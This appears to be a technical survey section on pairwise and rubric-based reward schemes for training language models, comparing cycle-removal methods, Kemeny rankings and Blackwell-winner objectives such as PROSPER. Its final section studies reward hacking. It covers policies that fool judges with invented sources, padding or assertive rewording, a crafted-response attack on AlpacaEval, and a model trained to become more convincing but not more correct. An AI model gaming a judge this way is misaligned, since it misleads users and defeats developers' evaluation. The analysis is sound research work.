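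*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) returns to the round robin but compares responses on one rubric item at a time. It adds items gradually, giving the newest half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the earlier ones. The reward is a weighted sum of win rates, so it equals the win rate under a weighted average of the per-item preferences. That average can be cyclic even if the preferences on each item are not. Each new item also changes the weights, so the equilibrium moves during training even if the policy stays the same.

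### Pairwise rewards in large training runs

The *Kimi K2* technical report describes training the model with pairwise comparisons of its own responses. The model makes these comparisons using several sets of rubrics, some written by people, and the results are used to rank all the responses. A complete ranking has to break any cycle among the responses, as ArenaRL's does.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a different scheme in more detail. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. Judging all 120 pairs would take too much compute, according to the report, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each only with its two neighbors. This takes 16 comparisons, each made in both orders. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that NVIDIA trained further on human preferences, reasons about both responses and scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It also separately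 rates which is better, to break ties. A response's base reward is its average score over its two comparisons.

Averaging scores instead of wins makes the objective partly scalar. If a response received the same helpfulness score against every opponent, the reward would be an ordinary scalar and could not produce a cycle. If the scores depended only on who won, the scheme would be self-play with two opponents per response. A real judge probably falls between these cases. The zero-sum analysis also no longer applies exactly, because two good responses can both score 5 but cannot both win.

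If the judge gives each winner in the hard cycle of three a 4 and each loser a 3, every response in a ring of three averages 3.5, so all three get the same base reward. In a ring of 16, the three may never be compared with each other. Each response's reward then depends on which two neighbours it drew, and the cycle adds noise from one prompt to the next.

When base rewards tie, the other reward terms determine how responses rank. *Nemotron 3 Nano* adds a bonus for brevity because the model's reasoning grew rapidly during training, although the judge received only the final answers. The formula rescales reasoning lengths within each group, so the response with the shortest reasoning gets half a point more than the one with the longest, however small the difference in length. The same rule applies separately to the final answers. A group whose base rewards all tied because of a cycle would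 therefore train the policy to be brief. The shortest response can earn a further bonus only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs to improve the quality of the training signal. It kept the averaging of scores and the length adjustments. In the same group of 16, each response would have 15 opponents instead of 2, so its reward would depend much less on which opponents it happened to get. The opponents still come from the current policy, however, so to the extent that scores depend on the opponent, the training objective still changes as the policy learns.

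## Removing cycles before training

When a group's verdicts form a preference cycle, a developer can treat one verdict as a mistake, discard it and train on the rest. Several methods do this, choosing the verdict in different ways, but all assume that the judge would rank consistently if it made no errors.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues propose Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), a method that turns a group's verdicts into rewards in four steps.

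1. The judge compares every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie adds no arrow.
2. A greedy procedure orders the responses. Any response with no losses goes to the front and any with no wins goes to the back. If all the remaining responses have both, the one with the most wins minus losses among them goes next at the front.
3. The method deletes every arrow that points from a later response to an earlier one.
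4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses on the remaining arrows.

Suppose each of five responses, V, W, X, Y and Z, beats all those listed after it, except that Z beats W. V has no losses, so it ranks first. Among the remaining four, W and X tie with two wins and one loss each. If W ranks second, X, Y and Z follow in order, and only Z's win over W contradicts the ranking.

| | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After deleting Z over W |
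|---|---|---|
| **V** | 4 | 4 |
| **W** | 0 | 1 |
| **X** | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | −2 | −2 |
| **Z** | −2 | −3 |

A win-rate reward gives W and X the same score, and likewise Y and Z, while TCR separates each pair. The deleted verdict belongs to two three-way cycles, and every other verdict belongs to at most one.

The result depends on how the procedure breaks the tie between W and X. If X goes first, the procedure has to delete two verdicts instead of one, and X ranks above W even though W beat it. A set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycles is called a feedback arc set. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard in general, but with eight responses a program can check all 40,320 possible rankings.

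If a group has no cycle, the procedure deletes nothing. The rewards then match win rates, up to scale, as long as a tie counts as half a win. TCR can therefore change training only through groups that contain a cycle.

### Kemeny ranking and the noise model

The order that contradicts the fewest verdicts is the Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces its statistical justification to Condorcet, who assumed that every voter ranks each pair correctly with the same probability. Suppose there is a true ranking, and each of $N$ independent verdicts agrees with it with probability $p > \tfrac12$. If a candidate ranking agrees with $a$ of the verdicts, their probability under that ranking is

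$$p^a(1-p)^{N-a} = (1-p)^N\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^a.$$

This increases with $a$, so the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most verdicts. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out, a single voter's best guesses about each pair may form a cycle even if the truth is a ranking.

In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, suppose the 20 verdicts for each pair match these probabilities exactly.

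| Ranking | Verdicts that agree, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| **A, B, C** | 34 |
| **C, A, B** | 32 |
| **B, C, A** | 30 |
| **A, C, B** | 30 |
| **B, A, C** | 28 |
| **C, B, A** | 26 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. If $p = 0.6$ and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, this ranking has a 51% chance of being the true ranking.

However, the response at the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) proves that when $p$ is close enough to one half, the response most likely to be best is the one with the most total wins, as under Borda. In the earlier colour example, three of the five people rank blue first, although red has more total wins. The most likely ranking always starts with blue, but if $p$ is below about 0.59, red is more likely to be the best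 colour. This is a reason to use plain win rates when verdicts are very noisy.

The model also assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every pair, however close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors are more common on close pairs, and the best-fitting rewards rank responses by total wins, which would leave W and X tied. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) shows that only some voting rules have a noise model under which their output is the most likely truth. Justifying the Kemeny ranking by treating cycles as noise therefore also requires assuming that the noise has roughly the right form.

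### How well TCR trains a policy

Liu and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| **Win rate** | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| **Elo** | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
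| **TCR** | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

With the larger model, TCR leads win rate by 1.3 points (about 2.0 standard errors) and Elo by 0.9 points (about 1.3 standard errors). Neither difference is significant at the 5% level.

Other results make it more likely that TCR's advantage is real. In further runs with four judge prompts, TCR beat win rate on every prompt, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and its average lead of 1.2 points is probably too large to be chance. On the first turn of MT-Bench, TCR beat win rate by about half a point out of ten with both models, much more than scores varied between runs. On WritingBench, TCR beat win rate with one model and tied it with the other.

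Removing cycles may not have produced the advantage. The same paper tested HodgeRank, the least-squares method described earlier. When the fit includes every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so they should equal the win-rate rewards after GRPO standardizes both, unless the win-rate baseline treated ties differently. Yet HodgeRank scored 52.5, 0.9 points above win rate and only 0.4 below TCR. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle gave 51.6, the same as leaving the cycles in.

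TCR also led by 0.8 points with the most cautious judge prompt, which produced cycles in only 2.3% of groups on RewardBench 2. Cycles may have been more common in training, where all responses came from one policy, but the paper doesn't report how many groups TCR changed.

The best evidence that the method finds errors comes from simulations with 8 to 12 responses and a known true ranking. About 85% of the verdicts it deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. Smaller groups provide much less information. In a cycle of three, every response has one win and one loss, so the method has to choose arbitrarily which verdict to delete. If the judge gets 10% of pairs wrong, a random deletion from such a cycle removes an error only 37% of the time.

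### Cleaning a judge's training data

ELSPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, filters the comparisons used to train a judge rather than the rewards used to train a policy. It starts from the strongly connected components that underlie its measure of non-transitivity, which are sets in which chains of wins and ties link every response to every other. Within each component, ELSPR replaces the original arrows with a ranking by number of wins, treating equal numbers as a tie. It then keeps only the training examples that agree with the new graph.

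In the five-response example, W, X, Y and Z form one component, with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. ELSPR ties W with X and Y with Z, so it drops three comparisons (those two pairs and Z's win over W), whereas TCR deletes only one. When a component is just a cycle of three responses, ELSPR ties all three and drops every comparison. This wastes data if two of the verdicts are sound, but it avoids producing an unsupported ranking.

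Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max label comparisons and trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on those labels. Filtering removed about 20% of the data and lowered the share of non-transitive responses from 64.3% to 50.5%, averaged over five test sets. Removing a random 20% made little difference. But this measure also counts conflicts that involve ties. And if Qwen2.5-Max's verdict on a pair changed with the order of the responses, the filter always removes at least one of the two contradictory examples, so the improvement may come largely from reduced position bias rather than fewer cycles.

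The trained judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The human check in the conference version by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, supports the filter more strongly. It suggests that many of the discarded labels were close to guesses, so removing them loses little information. Yu and colleagues did not test whether using the judge trained on filtered labels produces a better policy.

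### Merging several judges

Another way to reduce noise is to combine judges before removing cycles. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise (PGED, or GED in some versions). The method adds up the judges' preferences on each pair, so an arrow's weight reflects how strongly they agree. It then uses the same kind of greedy procedure as TCR to look for the feedback arc set with the smallest total weight. Finally, it ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it by following the arrows.

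Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if each judge's graph is an independent noisy copy of it and fewer than half the arrows are wrong. For ten responses and a 10% error rate, their bound guarantees a 95% chance of success with 94 judges. A standard inequality gives the same guarantee for a plain majority vote on each pair with only 22 judges. The theorem therefore shows that voting helps, but not that removing cycles helps further. Language models also tend to share biases, which violates the independence assumption.

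The experiments test cycle removal separately. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three small judges chose among them. The chosen answers averaged 56.05 across five benchmarks with cycle removal and 54.87 without it. Removing cycles also helped each of four judges used alone, and every comparison showed a gain on all five benchmarks.

Part of the gain may come from how PGED ranks responses. In a cycle, a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other, so all the responses in it get the same count, and PGED breaks the tie by label. If the version without cycle removal used the same rule, it ignored how often each response won. Ranking by total wins would have been a fairer baseline. Most of the benchmarks also had questions with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics problems, where it is reasonable to treat a preference for a wrong answer as an error.

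### When the cycle is not a mistake

In the running example, the weakest verdict is C's win over A. PGED removes it if the weights follow the judge's probabilities. So does *ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024), in which a model judges its own responses. ContraSolver treats the least confident verdict in a cycle as the mistake and trains the model with DPO on the others, here A over B and B over C. In the paper's tests on two models and three sets of harmful requests, the share of safe answers was 0.4 to 12 points higher than with training on the most confident pairs.

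After the deletion, wins minus losses give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If the true ranking is A, B, C and the judge erred on the last pair, the deletion is a useful repair. Without it, a win-rate reward based on one verdict per pair would have given all three responses the same score.

But suppose C really is clearer and briefer than A, and the judge prefers whichever response wins on more criteria. Then C's win over A is as valid as the other two verdicts, and the ranking A, B, C misrepresents the judge's preferences. That ranking gives C the lowest reward, although the Nash policy would choose C half the time.

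Repeating the comparisons in both orders can distinguish a real cycle from one produced by chance, but 20 verdicts per pair are too few. If A is truly better than C, A could still win only 9 of 20 comparisons by chance, whereas it would be very unlikely to win only 450 of 1,000.

Deleting the narrowest verdict has an advantage even when the cycle is real. In a cycle of three, it ranks the response with the narrowest defeat first, and here that response is A. If a developer needs one fixed answer, A is the least exploitable choice.

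In training, however, the repair may not keep A first, because the group contains repeated samples. Suppose a policy that mostly answers A produces 10 copies of A, 2 of B and 4 of C. The judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and identical responses tie. The smallest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle is now B's 8 wins over C, and removing them gives the order C, A, B.

| | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After TCR |
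|---|---|---|
| **Each copy of A** | −2 | −2 |
| **Each copy of B** | −6 | −10 |
| **Each copy of C** | +8 | +10 |

Training then moves the policy towards C, just as it would with win rates. The repair makes every group consistent with a ranking, but the ranking changes with the policy, so the policy can still cycle. The repair also deletes B's wins over C, which lowers B's reward and makes B rarer just before B is needed to counter C.

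## Training on several criteria without merging them

Deleting verdicts makes sense if a preference cycle is a mistake. If the cycle comes from merging several criteria into one verdict, a developer can instead keep a separate preference function $P^k$ for each criterion $k$ and look for a policy that no rival beats badly on any criterion.

### The Blackwell winner

Ideally, a policy would win at least half the time against every rival on every criterion, but often no such policy exists. Suppose the judge is certain that response X is more accurate than Y and that Y is briefer than X. A policy that always answers X then loses every time on brevity to one that always answers Y.

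Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, look for the policy that comes closest to the ideal. The developer specifies a target set of acceptable win rates, and the Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay nearest to that set against its worst rival. The name refers to David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. If the target is one half on every criterion and the largest shortfall measures the distance, the Blackwell winner solves

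$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \min_k P^k(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This policy maximizes its lowest win rate across all criteria and rivals. The table gives the win rates of a policy that answers X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise.

| Rival always answers | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | $p/2$ | $1 - p/2$ |
| **Y** | $1/2 + p/2$ | $(1-p)/2$ |

The worst case is the smaller of $p/2$ and $(1-p)/2$, so the Blackwell winner gives each response half the time and guarantees 25%. Bhatia and colleagues use this example to prove that a weighted sum of the criteria cannot always find the Blackwell winner. The Nash policy always answers X if accuracy has more than half the weight and always answers Y if it has less, while all policies tie if the weights are equal.

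An even mixture is not very attractive here, since every user gets an answer that is either less accurate or longer than it could be. But the rule selects a compromise when a good enough one is available. Suppose a third response, Z, wins against X 30% of the time on accuracy and 60% on brevity, and against Y 60% of the time on accuracy and 30% on brevity. Always answering Z guarantees 30%, which no mixture can match. No weighted sum selects Z, because X beats both others if accuracy has more weight, Y does if brevity has more, and with equal weights Z loses to each of them 55% of the time.

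Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on simulated driving. Fifty people compared five driving policies overall and on five criteria, including predictability and collision risk. The same policy won the overall comparison and all nine weighted sums of the criteria. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets and showed them to 41 people. Against the overall winner, one got 66% of the votes and the other got 29%, so the result depended heavily on the choice of target set. The reported p-value for the successful mixture is 0.03, and allowing for the two attempts roughly doubles it. The simulated car switched policies every 18 time steps, so viewers could see a blend of styles, whereas a language model's user would see a response from only one policy in the mixture.

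### Why ordinary self-play no longer works

Kroer (2020) recalls in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* that in a zero-sum game with one payoff, each player can secure the value of the game whatever the other does. With two criteria, the order of play matters. If the policy in the example commits first, it can guarantee only 25%. If the rival commits first, the policy can copy it and get 50% on both criteria. The minimax theorem does not apply here because it requires the payoff to be convex in the rival's mixture, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave.

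Self-play relies on the game being the same for both players. A policy always ties with itself on every criterion, and in the example, any change that raises one win rate lowers the other. Every policy is therefore a best reply to itself, so self-play can stop at any policy, including one that always answers X.

Rewarding each response by its worst win rate against the current policy does not help. X's reward would be $p/2$ and Y's would be $(1-p)/2$, so training would favour whichever response was already more common until the other disappeared.

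### PROSPER, step by step

*Back to Blackwell*, the 2026 paper that compared joint and item-by-item checklist judging, avoids self-play by working out the best rival with a formula. Zhang and colleagues define the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner as the policy that solves, for each prompt,

$$\max_\pi \min_k \min_{\pi'} \Big[P^k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

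The penalty for moving away from the reference policy applies only to the rival. The algorithm, PROSPER (Preference Optimization with a Single Player over Entire Rubrics), has four steps.

1. **Solve for the rival.** On criterion $k$, the best rival is $\pi'_k(y') \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{-P^k(\pi \succ y')/\beta}$. This is the reference policy with extra weight on responses that beat the current policy. Substituting it into the objective leaves $$V_k(\pi) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{-P^k(\pi \succ y')/\beta}\Big].$$
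2. **Pick the worst criterion for the prompt.** This is the $k$ with the lowest $V_k$. Letting the adversary mix criteria would change nothing, because the value is concave in the mixing weights and so has its minimum at a single criterion.
3. **Compute the gradient.** For a response $z$, it is $g(z) = P^k(z \succ \pi'_k)$, the win rate of $z$ against that rival on that criterion.
4. **Regress the policy on the gradient.** The developer samples $z$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and $z'$ from the reference, then minimizes $$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi(z)}{\pi_t(z)} - \log\tfrac{\pi(z')}{\pi_t(z')}\Big] - \big[g(z) - g(z')\big]\Big)^2.$$ An exact fit gives the exponential update with $g$ in place of the win rate against the current policy.

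Suppose the policy answers X 70% of the time, the reference answers X and Y equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$. The policy's value is 0.42 on accuracy and 0.22 on brevity, so brevity is the worst criterion. The rival for brevity answers Y 99% of the time, and one update with $\eta = 1$ lowers X's share to 59%. If X's share falls below half, accuracy becomes the worst criterion and training moves the policy back towards X. Smaller steps keep the policy closer to the even mixture.

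Since the formula replaces the rival, training maximizes a fixed concave function and does not cycle if the steps are small enough, even when the preferences on a single criterion are cyclic. If the running example, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, is the only criterion and the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, the optimum at $\beta = 0.01$ is 37% A, 15% B and 48% C, close to the Nash policy's 33%, 17% and 50%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum is 70% A, 3% B and 27% C, and always answering C beats that policy 53% of the time.

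A large $\beta$ also keeps the policy close to the reference indirectly. It holds the rival near the reference, and the policy's best way to handle such a rival on both criteria is to copy the reference too. If the reference answers X 90% of the time in the two-criterion example, the optimal share of X is 52% at $\beta = 0.01$, 71% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 90% at $\beta = 1$.

### The guarantee

Let $V(\pi)$ be the average over prompts of the worst criterion's value, and let $\varepsilon$ bound the average squared error of the regression at each step. Zhang and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates, at least one policy $\hat\pi$ from the run satisfies

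$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le O\Big(\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The coverage term $C$ is large when the optimal policy relies on responses that the reference rarely produces. If the optimal policy produces a response half the time and the reference produces it 0.1% of the time, $C$ is at least 500. The second term is then at least 22 times as large as it would be with perfect coverage, and more updates do not reduce it.

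The theorem does not identify which policy from the run meets the bound. A mixture of all the policies also meets it because $V$ is concave, but the final policy may not.

### Results on language models

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct models on WildChecklists, a set of user prompts, each with its own checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset and the baseline method. In the baseline, a judge scores each response alone from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and the reward is the average of these scores, weighted by importance scores a language model assigns. For PROSPER, Qwen3-14B instead compared pairs of responses on each item.

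Zhang and colleagues also tested two simplified versions of PROSPER. In one, the judge gave a single joint preference for the whole checklist. The other kept the criteria separate but fixed the rival at the reference policy, which optimizes a bound on the full objective. They credit this idea to *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). The table gives scores on Arena-Hard and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

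| | 7B, Arena-Hard | 7B, AlpacaEval | 3B, Arena-Hard | 3B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 42.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| **Weighted checklist** | 42.5 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| **Joint judgment** | 44.2 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| **Fixed rival** | 47.6 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| **PROSPER** | 49.2 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 |

PROSPER beat the weighted checklist on both benchmarks at both sizes, but the methods differed in more than aggregation, because the baseline's judge scored responses one at a time. The baseline may also have been weak. Zhang and colleagues' re-implementation scored 17.2 on AlpacaEval, while the checkpoint that Viswanathan and colleagues released scored 28.1. PROSPER's Arena-Hard scores may be slightly high, because Zhang and colleagues used that benchmark to choose how much data to filter out.

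In a simplified version of PROSPER with a fixed rival, the 7B model gained 5.2 of the full method's 6.8 points on Arena-Hard, and the 3B model gained 4.5 of 5.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on an adversarial rival. The evidence on separate criteria is mixed. The version with a joint judge scored slightly higher than full PROSPER on AlpacaEval at 7B but far lower at 3B.

No version averaged the same item-by-item preferences, so the results do not show that the worst-criterion rule is better than a plain average. Qwen3-14B preferred the 7B PROSPER policy to the starting model about three quarters of the time on held-out prompts, but this figure averages over checklist items. Results on the worst item would have tested the objective more directly.

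After training, the average score on five benchmarks of general abilities, including IFEval and MMLU, fell from 72.6 to 71.7 for the 7B model and from 65.6 to 64.7 for the 3B model.

Judging took about 50 hours per epoch on 16 GPUs, or 93% of the total GPU time. The judge gave ten verdicts for each pair and item, five in each order, so comparing four responses with two reference samples on a five-item checklist could take 400 calls for one prompt. Even with this much judging, Zhang and colleagues used only two samples from each policy to estimate the rival and the worst criterion. Taking the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to select a criterion that scored low by chance, and longer checklists make this more likely.

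### Sums, majority votes and vetoes

Under the worst-criterion rule, a single checklist item can offset many others. With two responses, let $m_X$ be the judge's largest margin over one half for X on any criterion, and $m_Y$ its largest margin for Y. If both are positive, the Blackwell winner answers X with probability $m_X/(m_X + m_Y)$, however many criteria favour each response. Suppose the judge prefers X 90% of the time on each of nine sound criteria and prefers Y 90% of the time on one badly written criterion. The policy then splits evenly between the two, whereas an equal-weight sum or a majority vote over criteria would lead to X every time. If the judge prefers Y only 60% of the time on the bad criterion, X's share rises to 80%. A criterion on which the judge is indifferent has no effect on the split.

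Long checklists also weaken the guarantee. If each of $K$ criteria has a different response that always beats every other response on it, no policy can guarantee a win rate above $1/(2K)$ on every criterion, which is 5% for ten criteria.

A veto prevents a policy from making up for a serious failure with easy points, as it can under a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Requiring related criteria to be met together, with their wording unchanged, brought the physician-criteria score to 34.9. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once brought it to 36.7, so keeping the criteria separate is not the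 only way to reduce the loss. A veto for every item is cruder than grouping related criteria, because it protects a reminder to drink water as strongly as an emergency referral.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights in a sum do not give criteria equal influence, because the judge separates good responses from bad ones by a wider gap on some criteria than on others. The worst-criterion rule has a similar problem. A criterion on which the judge is always confident produces large margins, so it is more likely to be the worst one and to steer training.

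A majority vote over criteria avoids differences in scale and keeps one bad item from deciding the result. However, it ignores margins and can create the cycles that separate criteria were meant to avoid. The Nash policy can still handle those cycles, but it guarantees half the majority votes rather than a minimum on each criterion. Scoring each response separately by the number of criteria it satisfies cannot create cycles, but it produces many ties. In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, these counts put 31% of response groups in fully correct order, compared with 75% for sums of raw scores.

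How much the aggregation rule matters also depends on the checklist. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from hierarchical aggregation or a more elaborate weighting scheme. Both alternatives still let a strong result on one criterion offset a weak result on another, so the comparison does not test a veto. It does suggest that rewriting a bad criterion may help more than reweighting it.

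## Whether pairwise judging resists or enables exploitation

Exploitation can mean two things in preference training. A rival policy can exploit the trained policy by beating it more than half the time under the judge. The trained policy can exploit the judge by winning comparisons without giving better answers. No rival can exploit the Nash policy, but its success may depend entirely on exploiting the judge.

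Suppose we add a response D to the running example, which has probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 around the loop. D fools the judge, perhaps by citing sources that don't exist, and the judge prefers it to each of the other responses 90% of the time. D is therefore a Condorcet winner, and the only Nash policy always answers D. That policy has a duality gap of zero under the judge. But if readers who check the sources prefer each of the other responses to D 90% of the time, any policy that answers only A, B or C beats the Nash policy 90% of the time with those readers.

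A Bradley–Terry reward would also rank D first, because D has the highest Borda score. The fault is in the judge, and changing the objective does not fix it.

Real judges have weaknesses of this kind. Tsai and colleagues cite an attack by Zheng and colleagues (2025) on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model gave the same crafted response to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

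A KL penalty delays the problem if the reference policy rarely writes D. In the penalized equilibrium, D's odds against the other answers are about $e^{0.4/\beta}$ times what they are under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes D 0.1% of the time, the trained policy writes it about 5% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 75% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

### Tricks that another response can expose

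The Nash policy offers some protection if the judge detects the trick in at least one comparison. Suppose C quotes the real sources, and the judge detects D's inventions when comparing the two. C now beats D 80% of the time, while D still beats A and B 90% of the time.

| | Borda score | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.40 | 0% |
| **B** | 0.35 | 37.5% |
| **C** | 0.58 | 50% |
| **D** | 0.67 | 12.5% |

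D still has the highest Borda score, so an unpenalized policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward would always answer D. The Nash policy answers D one time in eight. Adding copies of A or B to the pool would raise D's Borda score further but leave its share of the Nash policy unchanged.

Biases for length or style offer no such protection, because they act on every pair and can do harm even without cycles. If the judge prefers whichever answer sounds more confident, there is no equivalent of C. The most confident answer beats all the others, so the Nash policy always gives it.

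Position bias is different because the policy does not control the order in which the judge reads the responses.

### Opponents that learn the same tricks

In the first version of the example, self-play doesn't prevent exploitation, even though the opponent learns every trick too. As the policy adopts D, D's win rate falls from 90% to 50%, but the average win rate of the other answers falls from 50% to 10%. D therefore keeps its 40-point lead, and training continues to favour it.

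A moving opponent can even make a bias worse. Suppose all answers are equally good, but the judge prefers an answer twice as long 70% of the time, and each further doubling multiplies the odds by the same factor. Against a fixed answer of 100 words, a 3,200-word answer wins 98.6% of the time and a 6,400-word answer wins 99.4%, so further padding gains almost nothing. Against the policy's own answers, however, doubling the length raises the win rate from 50% to 70% at any length, so the incentive to pad never weakens. This judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and training on its unbounded scalar reward would create the same constant incentive.

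In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe Pairwise-RL, a method developed at ByteDance that compares each new response with a fixed anchor answer to the same prompt. A scalar reward model picks the anchor from the starting model's own samples. The reward is the probability that the new response beats the anchor, averaged over both orders. They argue that this limits reward hacking because the sigmoid used to compute the probability flattens once a response is clearly ahead.

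With a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary training on a scalar reward. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks. Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, but they did not measure hacking separately. The pairwise judge was also more accurate on two of their three test sets, which alone could explain the gains. A run with a scalar reward model and the same anchors and sigmoid would help distinguish these explanations. Preference cycles can't explain the gains, because with one fixed anchor per prompt, each response has a single expected reward.

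Self-play also hides exploitation from a developer who watches the training reward. When a policy learns to fool a judge that scores responses separately, the average score rises, which at least gives the developer a reason to check the outputs. In a round robin, the average reward is always one half, so it doesn't rise when the policy learns to fool the judge.

### Are pairwise judges easier to fool?

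Comparing two responses directly can reveal differences that scoring them separately misses. In the ByteDance experiments, the pairwise judge agreed with human labels more often than the scalar model did, both on responses like those in its training data (69.5% versus 65.8%) and on prompts from outside that distribution (74.4% versus 70.9%). The two did about equally well on RewardBench.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (*J1*, 2025) trained pairwise judges and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 synthetic comparisons. Pointwise judges score one response at a time. The researchers tested both kinds on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The larger pairwise judge chose the correct answer in both orders 61.2% of the time, and its verdict changed with the order on 21.9% of pairs. The pointwise judge gave the correct answer a higher score 65.0% of the time and tied on 13.7%.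 The researchers conclude that pointwise judging does better on this stricter measure. But if a changed verdict and a tie each count as half right, both judges score about 72%.

In the same experiments, a smaller pairwise judge scored good and bad answers further apart than its pointwise counterpart did. This is useful when the difference between the answers is real, but it can also magnify differences that should not count.

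In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with features that should be irrelevant. They recorded four open-weight judges' preferences between answers from MT-Bench, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. About 35% of the pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of those based on separate scores from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting.

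These flip rates probably exaggerate the difference in robustness. A judge that gave every answer 5 out of 7 would never flip, but it would be useless. Some rewrites may also have improved the answers, and MT-Bench has no answer key for checking that.

A second experiment is more convincing because a script could check whether answers followed the formatting instructions in each prompt. Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke some of them. When they made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy based on separate scores barely changed. Insensitive scoring can't explain that stability, because a judge has to score the better answer higher to get the pair right.

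When both answers followed every instruction, pointwise judges, which score each answer separately, tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%. In training, a trick that only produces a tie earns no extra reward. But group-relative methods that divide by the standard deviation can still reward the trick if a pointwise judge gives fractional scores. If a more assertive answer gets 6.02 instead of 6.00, dividing by the standard deviation can turn that difference into an advantage as large as one from a much wider gap.

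### Robustness to rewrites is not robustness to training

A judge that withstands a fixed set of rewrites may still fail when a policy is trained against it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own pointwise verdicts. The model answered grade-school math questions, judged each answer without seeing the solution, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

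The errors also fooled other judges. After training, a panel of three models from different families still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the acceptance rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from optimizing against the judge.

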